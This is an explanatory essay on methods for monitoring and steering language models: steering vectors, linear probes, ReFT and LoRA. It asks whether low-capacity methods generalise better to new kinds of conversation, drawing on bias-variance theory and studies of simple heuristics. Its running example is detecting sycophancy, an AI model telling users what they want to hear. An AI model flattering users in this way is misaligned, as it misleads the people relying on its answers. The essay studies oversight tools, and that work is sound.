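# When simple, low-capacity methods are the better choice for monitoring and steering AI models

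## What are steering vectors, probes, representation fine-tuning and LoRA?

Steering vectors, linear probes, representation fine-tuning and LoRA are methods for detecting or changing a behaviour in a language model after its main training. They differ mainly in how much they can learn from examples. A steering vector consists of a few thousand numbers, while full fine-tuning, the highest-capacity alternative, adjusts billions.

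Suppose an overseer, the person or team responsible for a model's conduct, worries about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The overseer has three hundred replies, each labeled sycophantic or honest, nearly all from conversations in which a user wanted comments on an essay. Next month the model will advise people on diets and divorce settlements. The overseer has no labels for those conversations and has to choose a method now.

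### Activations, layers and weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, processes the result and adds its output to the running vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes this arrangement as a stream. The model predicts the next token from the last vector in the stream. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and its length d is called the hidden dimension. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096.

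A model's activations change with each input, but its weights stay the same until someone trains it further. The weights are the entries of the matrices by which the layers multiply activations. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in which an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more probable. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) sorts methods for intervening on a model by what they change: prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations.

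### Steering vectors and linear probes

The two smallest methods assume that a model represents a concept such as truth or flattery, at least roughly, as a direction in the space of activations. If that is right, subtraction is enough to find the direction. The overseer runs the sycophantic replies through the model and averages their activations at one layer, which gives μ⁺, then does the same with the honest replies, which gives μ⁻. The difference-in-means vector is

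v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common and leaves every average difference between them, which may include more than sycophancy. If the sycophantic replies in the sample are also longer, v will partly encode reply length.

To steer, the overseer replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

while the model runs. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. Setting α to zero brings back the original model.

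*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that methods for computing v differ mainly in how many contrasting examples they use and in the layer and token position at which they read the activations. The 2023 work on activation engineering used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, so that the vector would capture little besides the behaviour.

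Steering vectors can also be learned by gradient descent instead of computed by averaging. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits v this way, so that adding it makes the model produce a set of sample responses, and fits α at the same time.

A linear probe reads activations and leaves them as they are. It computes

σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector of d numbers, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts its input to a number between 0 and 1, which the overseer can read as the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which picks the values that make the training labels most probable.

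The difference-in-means vector can also serve as w, and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a geometric reason to prefer it to logistic regression. If truth and an unrelated feature lie along directions that are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The tilt helps on data from the same source as the training data, but there is less reason to expect it to help on other data, where the unrelated feature may behave differently. Conversely, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes a method that adds a trained probe's weights to the activations as a steering vector.

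### Representation fine-tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning

A steering vector of this kind adds the same thing to an activation whatever the input. Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, lets the edit depend on the activation. The low-rank version in *ReFT* (2024) replaces h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of R are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and r is called the rank. Rh gives the position of h along those directions, and Wh + b gives the position the edit moves it to. The bracket is the difference between the two, which Rᵀ converts back into a vector with d entries. The edit therefore changes h only along those r directions. Gradient descent fits R, W and b, while the model's weights stay frozen.

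Setting W equal to R makes Wh and Rh cancel, leaving h + Rᵀb, which is h plus a fixed vector. Every steering vector is therefore a special case of rank-1 ReFT. ReFT can also vary the strength and direction of the change from input to input, or leave some inputs unchanged.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, works on the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W of the model (a different W from the one in ReFT) and use

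W + BA

in its place. If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, with r much smaller than d. For an incoming vector x the matrix now outputs Wx + BAx: A measures x along r directions, and B determines what to add for each measurement. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Once training is over, the overseer can add BA into W for good, and the model runs as fast as before.

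Full fine-tuning can change every weight, with no limit on the rank of the update. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA, applied to all the weight matrices, approaches the expressiveness of full fine-tuning as its rank r increases.

Prompting involves no training. The overseer either puts an instruction before the conversation, telling the model not to flatter, or gives the finished reply to a model and asks whether the reply is sycophantic. Labelled examples are used only to choose between wordings of the prompt. Because prompting takes so little work, Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025), a post by Zhengxuan Wu, advises researchers to begin any comparison of steering methods with a prompt.

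### How many parameters each method has

For a model with d = 4,096 and 32 layers, the counts are as follows.

| Method | Where it acts | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input | none | 0 |
| Steering vector | one layer | d | 4,096 |
| Linear probe | one layer | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| ReFT, rank 4 | one layer | 2 × 4 × d + 4 | 32,772 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | one square matrix in every layer | 2 × 16 × d × 32 | 4,194,304 |
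| Full fine-tuning | all weights | all weights | about 8 billion |

The LoRA in the table has 1,024 times as many parameters as the steering vector, and full fine-tuning has about two million times as many. These ratios depend on how widely someone applies each method. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* replaced a LoRA of about 175 million parameters with two vectors in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. The vectors had about 295,000 parameters in total.

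The parameter count is only a rough guide to capacity, the range of functions that a method can fit. Three hundred activations in a 4,096-dimensional space will almost always be linearly independent, in which case a linear probe can fit any set of labels, even random ones. A probe therefore has high capacity relative to the overseer's data. A difference-in-means vector has as many entries, but it cannot memorise labels in this way because the method does not search for the entries that fit them best.

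Marks and Tegmark's variant for data from the training source also requires far more estimation than its size suggests. It corrects the difference-in-means direction with the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how each pair of entries varies together. At d = 4,096, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, while the resulting probe has only about four thousand parameters.

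### Detecting a behaviour and changing it

Unlike a detector, which can only misjudge a reply, steering can make the reply worse. A large α may remove the flattery but also make the reply ungrammatical, so a fair test has to score more than the target behaviour. Bao and colleagues use the AxBench benchmark, which gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the intended concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

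A direction can be useful for detecting a behavior without being useful for steering it. For example, a direction may separate sycophantic from honest replies because it correlates with sycophancy, without helping to cause it. A probe along that direction would detect sycophancy well, but adding the direction to the activations would have little effect. Marks and Tegmark therefore test separately how well a direction classifies statements from other datasets and whether editing activations along it changes the model's answers.

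The most common measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

An overseer who wants to act on the scores also needs a threshold above which the detector flags a case. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged at that threshold, which AUROC does not measure. Suppose a model writes a million replies a day and a hundred of them are bad. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent will flag about ten thousand harmless replies, so even if it catches every bad one, only about one in a hundred flagged replies will be bad.

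A change in the data can also worsen one measure and not the other. If scores are all somewhat higher in conversations about diets than in conversations about essays, the AUROC for the diet conversations may be just as high, because it depends only on how they are ranked. But a threshold set on the essay conversations will flag far too many of the diet ones.

### Three ways in which new data can differ

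Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Distribution shift is the difference between the data used to build a method and the data it is later applied to. It has several forms, which can occur together.

The kind of input may change while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Marks and Tegmark's datasets of simple true and false statements provide a clean test of whether a probe still works after such a change. A researcher can fit the probe on sentences about which country a city is in, then test it on sentences about what a Spanish word means.

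The relation between input and label may change. For example, the overseer might decide that praise for a child's first poem no longer counts as sycophancy, which reverses the label for the same reply. No method, whatever its capacity, can infer this change from the old examples, so the overseer needs new labels.

A cue that correlated with the label in training may also stop doing so. In Marks and Tegmark's plain sentences about cities, the true statements are mostly the ones to which LLaMA-2-70B assigns high probability, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and log probability. When the sentences are negated, the correlation becomes −0.63, because "France" is still a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that relied on the association between Paris and France would score very well on the plain sentences but would tend to get the negated ones backwards.

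### The hypothesis

A surface feature is a cue that accompanies the behaviour in the training examples but isn't the behaviour itself. The hypothesis is that a method with fewer parameters has less room to learn surface features, and will therefore generalise better to unfamiliar inputs. This is related to the statistical argument that a simpler method can gain more from lower variance than it loses from higher bias.

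*Split personality training revealing latent knowledge*, a project led by Florian Dietz, trained a LoRA that makes a model review its own answers honestly. In a discussion of the project, a reader wondered whether a steering vector could replace the LoRA. A member of the team answered that the vector's smaller size might be an advantage. With fewer parameters, the model might be more likely to learn honesty itself than a set of heuristics, because "being honest probably doesn't take all that many parameters to encode". The researcher called this "pure speculation" and thought the quality of the training data mattered more than the choice of method. Another guess in the same discussion was that a steering vector is probably too small, and that the best LoRA might be fairly small.

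The argument assumes that the behaviour takes less capacity to encode than the shortcut. That is plausible when the shortcut is a messy collection of heuristics, but a shortcut can also be simple. Reply length, or the association between Paris and France, may well lie along a single direction, in which case a vector of 4,096 numbers can encode it as easily as sycophancy. A method limited to one direction might even do worse than one with more capacity if the shortcut separates the training examples more cleanly than the behaviour does.

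Panickssery and colleagues offer a different reason to expect steering vectors to carry over to new inputs: they act on representations of the behaviour that the model already has, whereas fine-tuning alters the whole model. On this view, steering vectors benefit from leaving the weights unchanged, not from having few parameters. If so, a fairly large edit to the activations of a frozen model should work well on unfamiliar data, while a tiny LoRA should keep much of the weakness of a large one. If the number of parameters matters instead, lowering a LoRA's rank should make it more reliable on such data.

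## Why can a rule that ignores information make smaller errors?

A smaller method may generalise better because part of any fitted method's error comes from the particular examples it was fitted on, and a method that takes less from its examples has less of this error. However, it has more of the error that comes from ignoring useful information. Which kind of error is larger depends on the amount of data, the new inputs and whether the thing being predicted still works as it did when the examples were collected.

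### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose an outcome Y depends on an input x through Y = m(x) + ε. Here m(x) is the average outcome at that input, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A forecaster fits a function f to a training sample and predicts Y with f(x). Another training sample would have given another f, so write f̄(x) for the average of f(x) over all possible training samples of the same size. The error on a new case is then

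Y − f(x) = ε + [m(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f(x)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because ε has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, the last bracket averages to zero by the definition of f̄, and the middle bracket is a constant. What remains is

expected squared error = σ² + [m(x) − f̄(x)]² + E[f(x) − f̄(x)]²

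where E means the average over training samples. The three terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, points out that the variance does not depend on the true answer at all. It measures only how far the predictions move from one training sample to the next.

No method can reduce the noise. Restricting a method usually raises its bias and lowers its variance. The restricted method makes smaller errors on average if its squared bias rises by less than its variance falls.

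*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) illustrates this with the daily temperatures of an invented town. The true yearly pattern is a cubic curve, and the forecaster sees 30 noisy readings. A degree-2 polynomial predicts the unseen days better than a degree-10 polynomial, even though only the latter can represent a cubic curve. The degree-10 polynomial bends to fit the noise, so it comes out differently for every sample. A cubic polynomial predicts best. With thousands of readings, the degree-10 polynomial would beat the degree-2 one, because variance shrinks as data accumulate and bias does not. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer) therefore calls "it avoids overfitting" a shorthand explanation, because variance depends on the method, the environment and the sample size together.

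### Fixed weights against regression

A small example makes the trade concrete. Let

y = 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ + ε

where the two predictors are uncorrelated, have mean zero and a variance of 1, and the noise has variance σ² = 4. One forecaster estimates the two weights by least-squares regression from n = 20 examples. The other ignores the examples and simply adds the predictors, which amounts to fixed weights of (1, 1). Psychologists have often tested equal weighting of this kind against regression.

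Call whatever a method's expected squared error exceeds the noise by its excess error. A fixed rule with weights a, when the true weights are w, has an excess error of

Σ vⱼ′(aⱼ − wⱼ)²

where vⱼ′ is the variance of predictor j among the new cases. All of it is bias. Regression gets the weights right on average, so its excess error is all variance. Its estimate of weight j has variance σ²/(nvⱼ), where vⱼ is the variance of predictor j in the training data: a slope is easier to estimate when the predictor covers a wide range. Multiplying by vⱼ′ and adding up gives

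(σ²/n) Σ vⱼ′/vⱼ

When the new cases resemble the old ones, both ratios are 1. The excess error of regression is then (4/20) × 2 = 0.4, and that of the fixed rule is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Regression needs 100 examples to match the fixed rule. The formula slightly understates regression's error, because it assumes that the sample variances equal the true variances. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives an exact result for normally distributed inputs, which replaces n with n − p − 1, where p is the number of predictors. This raises regression's excess error from 0.4 to about 0.47.

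The fixed rule relies on information from outside the 20 examples, because someone had to know or guess that both weights are positive and of similar size. If the true weights had been (3, −1), the fixed rule's excess error would have been 8, and regression's would still have been 0.4.

### Inputs that hardly varied in training

Now suppose the second predictor has a variance of only 0.1 in the training data but varies fully in the new cases. The overseer with three hundred replies about essays may well be in this position, since there can be directions in activation space along which essay conversations barely differ from one another but divorce conversations differ a lot.

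The excess error of regression becomes (4/20) × (1 + 10) = 2.2, and 2.0 of that comes from the second predictor. The fixed rule stays at 0.08, and regression now needs 550 examples to match it. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1.2² + 0.8² = 2.08, so with 20 examples regression does worse than ignoring both predictors.

A test on held-out cases from the training source would not reveal this problem. In such a test v′ equals v, both ratios are 1, and the excess error is 0.4 as before. The second weight is badly wrong in a typical sample, but this adds almost no error while the second predictor hardly varies.

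Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of the formula in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameters that make the training labels most probable, and is the same as least squares when the noise is normally distributed. Its excess error on shifted inputs is of the order of Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information the training inputs and the new inputs, respectively, provide about each parameter. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain the estimates are, and I_T measures how much that uncertainty affects error on the new inputs. For uncorrelated predictors, the trace is Σvⱼ′/vⱼ. A change in the average input also increases the trace, by r² if the training inputs are standardised and the new average is at distance r from the old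 one.

Ge and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case over a range of possible true weights. A fixed rule can still do better for particular weights. Equal weighting wins in the example because the true weights happen to lie near (1, 1), and it would lose for most other weights in the range.

### When the relation itself changes

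So far the true weights have been the same in the old and new cases. Suppose instead that the second weight changes from 0.8 to −0.8, much as the correlation between truth and probability changed sign when Marks and Tegmark negated their sentences about cities. The excess error of the fixed rule rises to 0.2² + 1.8² = 3.28. Regression with unlimited old data learns the old weights perfectly, so its excess error is 1.6² = 2.56. Both methods do worse than always predicting zero. The error bound in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) has a separate term for a change in the weights, and no refinement of the analysis can remove that term.

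A rule that used only the first predictor, with its correct weight of 1.2, would have an excess error of 0.64 both before and after the change, because the predictor it ignores is the one that changed. That error is relatively large before the change and relatively small after it. Equal weighting ignores the size of the weights but relies on their signs, so a change of sign affects it fully.

Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, turn this observation into a condition for preferring a linear model to a flexible one. They split the average outcome for a given input into a linear part, which is the same in the old and the new environment, and a nonlinear remainder, which they call g_s in the old (source) environment and g_t in the new (target) one. The remainder is uncorrelated with every linear function, and the inputs have the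 same distribution in both environments. An ideal flexible model learns the linear part plus g_s. An ideal linear model learns the linear part alone. The difference between their expected squared errors in the new environment is

error(flexible) − error(linear) = ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩

where ‖g_s‖² is the average square of g_s and ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ is the average product of the two remainders. The linear model therefore wins when ⟨g_s, g_t⟩/‖g_s‖² is below ½.

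If the nonlinear pattern keeps its shape in the new environment but shrinks to a fraction c of its old size, the flexible model overshoots by 1 − c of the old pattern and the linear model misses c of it. The linear model therefore has the smaller error when c is below a threshold of ½. With limited data, the flexible model usually also has the larger variance, which raises the threshold by half the extra variance divided by ‖g_s‖². If the extra variance is half as large as ‖g_s‖², the threshold rises to ¾, so the linear model has the smaller error even when 70 per cent of the pattern remains. Including variance requires further assumptions, which Lin and colleagues describe as strong, about how the estimation errors line up with the patterns.

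Unrecorded variables also explain why a nonlinear pattern might not hold in a new setting. A hospital records test results but not a patient's true state of health, so a model has to infer the true state from the results. An inference that worked at one hospital may fail at another that uses different equipment, even though health affects the outcome in the same way at both. Missing information alone doesn't cause this failure, because the relationship between the test results and the true state of health also has to change.

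The condition doesn't help when the unstable part is itself linear, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. This limits its use for monitoring language models, where a shortcut such as reply length may be linear. When a nonlinear pattern is stable, a model that cannot represent it will be less accurate. Even if the relation is stable, a linear fit can go wrong when the range of inputs shifts. For example, the best straight line for y = x² has a slope of about 2 near x = 1 and about 6 near x = 3. A restriction helps if the patterns it excludes overlap with the patterns that change, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether they do.

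### Decisions and rankings do not split so neatly

The decomposition applies to squared error, but an overseer with a detector cares more about how many replies the detector misclassifies and how well it ranks them. Heskes proved that a clean split into noise, bias and variance exists only for a family of error measures called g-Bregman divergences. The family includes squared error and, with a minor adjustment, the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises, but not the number of wrong decisions.

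A detector that flags replies scoring above 0.5 can have high variance and still classify a reply correctly every time. This happens if the reply should be flagged and its score ranges from 0.6 to 0.99 depending on the training sample. If a biased detector instead scores the reply 0.45 every time, it is always wrong despite having zero variance. Some variance would then help, because it would sometimes push the score above the threshold.

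AUROC is even less directly tied to squared error, because it depends only on ranking. Multiplying the fixed weights (1, 1) by ten raises the excess squared error from 0.08 to about 162 but leaves every ranking unchanged. A linear rule's ranking depends on the direction of its weight vector. Noise in the training sample changes that direction, so a method with low variance may well rank better, but no formula converts a reduction in variance into a gain in AUROC. Experiments are needed to show whether a simpler probe ranks better on unfamiliar data.

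### Double descent

Very large models often generalise well from few examples, even though, by the reasoning so far, a LoRA with four million parameters trained on three hundred replies should have enormous variance. In a pattern called double descent, error can fall as parameters are added, rise steeply as their number approaches the number of examples, and then fall again beyond it.

Belkin and colleagues derived an exact formula for the expected squared error of linear regression with p predictors chosen at random. In one of their cases, 100 predictors each carry a little information, the forecaster has 40 examples, and the noise variance is 0.04. The formula then gives these errors, noise included.

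| Predictors used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

When p is close to 40, there is almost no choice about which weights fit the training data perfectly, and the set that does often contains huge weights that cancel each other out only on the training examples. Beyond 40, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. As more predictors are added, these weights can get smaller, and noise in the labels has less effect on predictions for new cases.

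The same formula also shows that using fewer predictors can reduce error, provided that the forecaster knows which to keep. In Belkin and colleagues' second case, predictors differ in importance and enter the model in order, the most important first. With the settings they plot, the error is lowest, at about 0.12, with 14 predictors. Using all 100 again gives an error of 0.67, which is still lower than the error from a randomly chosen subset.

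Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent appears only because the parameter count is a poor measure of complexity. They re-ran the well-known demonstrations with decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that each one switches partway through from increasing one quantity to increasing another. In the tree experiment, the parameter count first rises because a single tree grows to its maximum size, and then because predictions are averaged over more and more trees, which reduces variance. When only one of the two quantities varies, the error follows an ordinary U-shaped or falling curve.

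The paper proposes replacing the raw count with an effective number of parameters. Many methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. The sum of the squares of those weights determines how much of the noise in the labels reaches the prediction, and the effective number of parameters is n times the average of this sum over the inputs in question. For least-squares regression on uncorrelated predictors, it equals Σvⱼ′/vⱼ. The two-weight regression in the example above therefore has two effective parameters on inputs like its training data and eleven on the shifted inputs, although the fitted model is the same. In all three demonstrations, the test errors again form U-shaped curves when plotted against the effective number on new inputs. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to neural networks trained on images and finds that bigger networks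 do not necessarily learn more complex functions for unseen inputs.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that measures of this kind are nearly defined by the generalisation error they are supposed to explain. They also distinguish the complexity of a model, which is the range of functions it could produce, from the complexity of the function it learned. A complex model can always produce a simple function, for example if all its parameters are zero. Similarly, LoRA's rank limits what it could learn, while the training data and procedure determine how much of that range it uses.

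Double descent probably matters little for language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. They suggest that the usual training methods, which limit effective capacity, may be the reason.

### Regularization and early stopping

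Regularization means adding a penalty to the training objective so that some solutions become less attractive without being ruled out. Ridge regression, the standard example, minimises the sum of squared errors plus k times the sum of squared weights. For uncorrelated predictors it multiplies each least-squares estimate by

nvⱼ/(nvⱼ + k)

In the shifted example, with n = 20 and k = 4, ridge regression keeps 83 per cent of the first weight's estimate and 33 per cent of the second's. It shrinks the second more because the training data contain less information about that weight.

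Early stopping has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. Gradient descent that starts from zero learns each weight at a speed proportional to the variance vⱼ of its predictor. After a training time t, which is roughly the number of steps times their size, the weight has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−vⱼt) of the distance to its least-squares estimate. At t = 5 that is 99 per cent for the first weight and 39 per cent for the second. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) matches a training time of t to a ridge penalty of k = n/t and proves that the error of the weights under early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that under ridge regression. The two methods are largely substitutes. In the experiments of *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), early stopping helped when the ridge penalty was weaker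 than its best value, but not once the penalty reached that value.

This also explains why a difference-in-means probe can't memorise labels the way a logistic regression probe can, although the two have nearly the same number of parameters. If logistic regression starts from zero weights, with as many positive as negative examples, its first step of gradient descent points exactly along the difference-in-means vector. A difference-in-means probe is therefore in effect a logistic regression probe that stopped training after one step. As the penalty in ridge regression grows without limit, the direction of its weights also approaches that of the difference-in-means vector.

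If a penalty can lower effective capacity this far, a hard limit on what a method can represent may be unnecessary. Wilson (2025) takes this view in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and recommends a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. On three problems of varying difficulty, Wilson compared a degree-2 polynomial, a degree-15 polynomial, and a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two at every sample size. It behaved like the degree-2 polynomial when data were few and used its higher powers when fitting the data required them.

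The worked example is partly consistent with Wilson. The table gives excess errors for the shifted case with 20 examples, where the second predictor has a variance of 0.1 in training and 1 in use. One row adds a method that penalises the squared distance from (1, 1) instead of from zero, with k = 100. The last column gives the excess error if the second weight has also changed to −0.8. Figures are rounded.

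| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | Effective parameters | Excess error if the weight changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 11 | 4.76 |
| Early stopping, t = 5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Ridge, towards (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 1.54 |
| Ridge, towards (1, 1) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 3.26 |
| Fixed weights (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 3.28 |

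While the relation holds, the penalty towards (1, 1) slightly outperforms the fixed rule, as Wilson would expect, though its strength was chosen using the true weights. Its influence would also shrink as more examples came in, whereas the fixed rule cannot adjust to data. The penalty towards zero makes less use of the second predictor, so it does much worse while the relation holds and much better when the second weight changes sign. Regression has the most effective parameters and the largest errors in both cases.

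Fine-tuning a language model changes the activations themselves and may distort features that were useful, whereas the predictors in the regression examples are fixed. A small learning rate and few training steps keep a LoRA close to the original model, much as early stopping keeps weights close to zero, so a large LoRA may have a modest effective capacity. The usual way to choose how strong to make these limits is to test on held-out examples from the training source, but the overseer can't learn from those examples whether a weight is about to change sign.

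## How often have simple heuristics beaten fitted models?

In the worked example, fixed weights beat regression because whoever chose them had guessed well. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how often such guesses are good enough on real data. Simple rules have often matched regression, and have sometimes beaten it by a few percentage points when there were few examples. With more data or against stronger methods, they usually do somewhat worse. Most of these tests used new cases from the same source as the training cases, so they are better evidence about small samples than about distribution shift.

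### Tallying and take-the-best

In this literature, a heuristic is a rule that by design ignores some of the available information. Tallying and take-the-best are both heuristics for judging which of two options ranks higher on an unknown quantity, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. Both rely on predictors, which psychologists call cues.

Tallying counts the cues that favour each option and picks the option with more. Using it requires knowing which option each cue favours, but not how much each cue matters.

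Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed in 1996 as a model of how people make such inferences, looks at one cue at a time. It begins with the cue of highest validity, where

validity = correct inferences from the cue / all inferences the cue allows

If the two options tie on that cue, the rule moves to the next. It decides by the first cue on which they differ and ignores the rest.

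Suppose we want to predict which of two schools has more dropouts. School A has lower attendance, while school B has lower test scores, poorer families and less involved parents. Attendance differed in 50 past pairs of schools, and the school with lower attendance had more dropouts in 40 of them, so attendance has a validity of 0.8. The other cues have validities of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6. Take-the-best stops at attendance, the most valid cue, and picks A. Tallying counts three cues for B and one for A, so it picks B.

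Tallying makes the same choices as a linear model with equal weights. Take-the-best does the same as a linear model with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, because the 8 for attendance is more than the other three combined. Regression estimates the weights from past cases, so its choice could match either rule's.

### Equal weights against regression

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) defines a linear model as improper if its weights are set by something other than an optimal fit, such as intuition, chance, or making them all equal. Three of its data sets can be used to compare equal weights with regression on new cases. The last two columns give the correlation between prediction and outcome.

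| Outcome | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes cites simulations in which regression needed 15 to 20 examples per predictor to beat equal weights. Regression clearly won on the patient data, which have 78 examples per predictor. The Illinois data have nine per predictor. The Oregon regression was fitted on half the students, or about 18 per predictor, and equal weights still won by a wide margin.

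Even random weights did respectably if they had the right signs. Over ten thousand random draws, their average correlations on the three data sets were 0.30, 0.51 and 0.39. Dawes explains this by what decision theorists call a flat maximum, meaning that large changes in the weights barely change the predictions when the weights are near the best ones. For example, if X and Y have equal variance and are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.93. Changing a sign has a much larger effect, since X + Y and X − Y do not correlate at all.

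Equal weighting therefore leaves the hard part to people, because experts had already chosen the predictors and knew whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. Dawes and a co-author had concluded in 1974 that success depends on choosing the right variables and then adding them up.

### The contest in 20 environments

Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the early demonstrations required regression to predict new cases but did not put equal weighting through the same test. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by testing the methods on 20 data sets. Every method learned from one part of a data set and then judged pairs of cases from the rest. The tasks included comparing Chicago high schools by dropout rate and fish by fertility, and ten of the data sets came from a regression textbook.

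Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages. The table includes Minimalist, a rule that works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on training data (%) | Correct on new data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73 | 69 |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77 | 68 |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69 | 65 |

Regression fitted the training data best but lost nine points on new data, while each of the other methods lost four. High variance would produce this pattern. The margins on new data were small, though. Take-the-best beat regression by three points, tallying beat it by one, and a rule that picks its cues at random came within three points of it.

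In *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, Collins describes the outcome as either a win for take-the-best or a tie with regression, depending on the specification. How the cues are coded may affect the result. In *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021) split each cue at its median, as earlier research on these data sets did, so that it records only whether a value is high or low. This discards information that regression could have used but the heuristics mostly could not.

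### More data and stronger rivals

A single average hides how the ranking of methods changes with the amount of data. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore plot learning curves, which show accuracy against the number of training cases. Their main task is judging which of two German cities is larger, using cues such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. In 2003, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues found that take-the-best matched or beat a neural network and other nonlinear methods with up to 40 per cent of the cities as training data, but fell behind with more. However, their test set included the training cities, which rewards memorising. When Brighton repeated the comparison with separate test cities, take-the-best led at every sample size. It also beat a linear perceptron, which is essentially logistic regression, and two algorithms that build decision trees.

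One variant of the experiment helps isolate the reason. Take-the-best ranks each cue by its validity across all pairs and ignores how the cues depend on one another. A "greedy" version recomputes validity at each step, using only the pairs that earlier cues left tied. Both versions can produce the same rules, and the greedy one fits the training data better, but on the city task its accuracy on new cases dropped to the level of the neural network and the decision trees. Estimating the dependencies added more error through variance than it removed.

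That result did not hold in an artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton also built, where the cues were uncorrelated and their importance fell steeply from one to the next. Take-the-best is in theory perfectly suited to such an environment and had almost no bias there, but the greedy version predicted better because its variance was lower.

The largest test, Şimşek and Buckmann's *Learning From Small Samples*, used 63 data sets of 13 to 601 objects each. After training on half the objects, the methods had the following average accuracy on the other half.

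| Method | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.747 |
| Decision tree (CART) | 0.746 |
| Take-the-best | 0.743 |
| Best single cue | 0.734 |
| Tallying | 0.725 |

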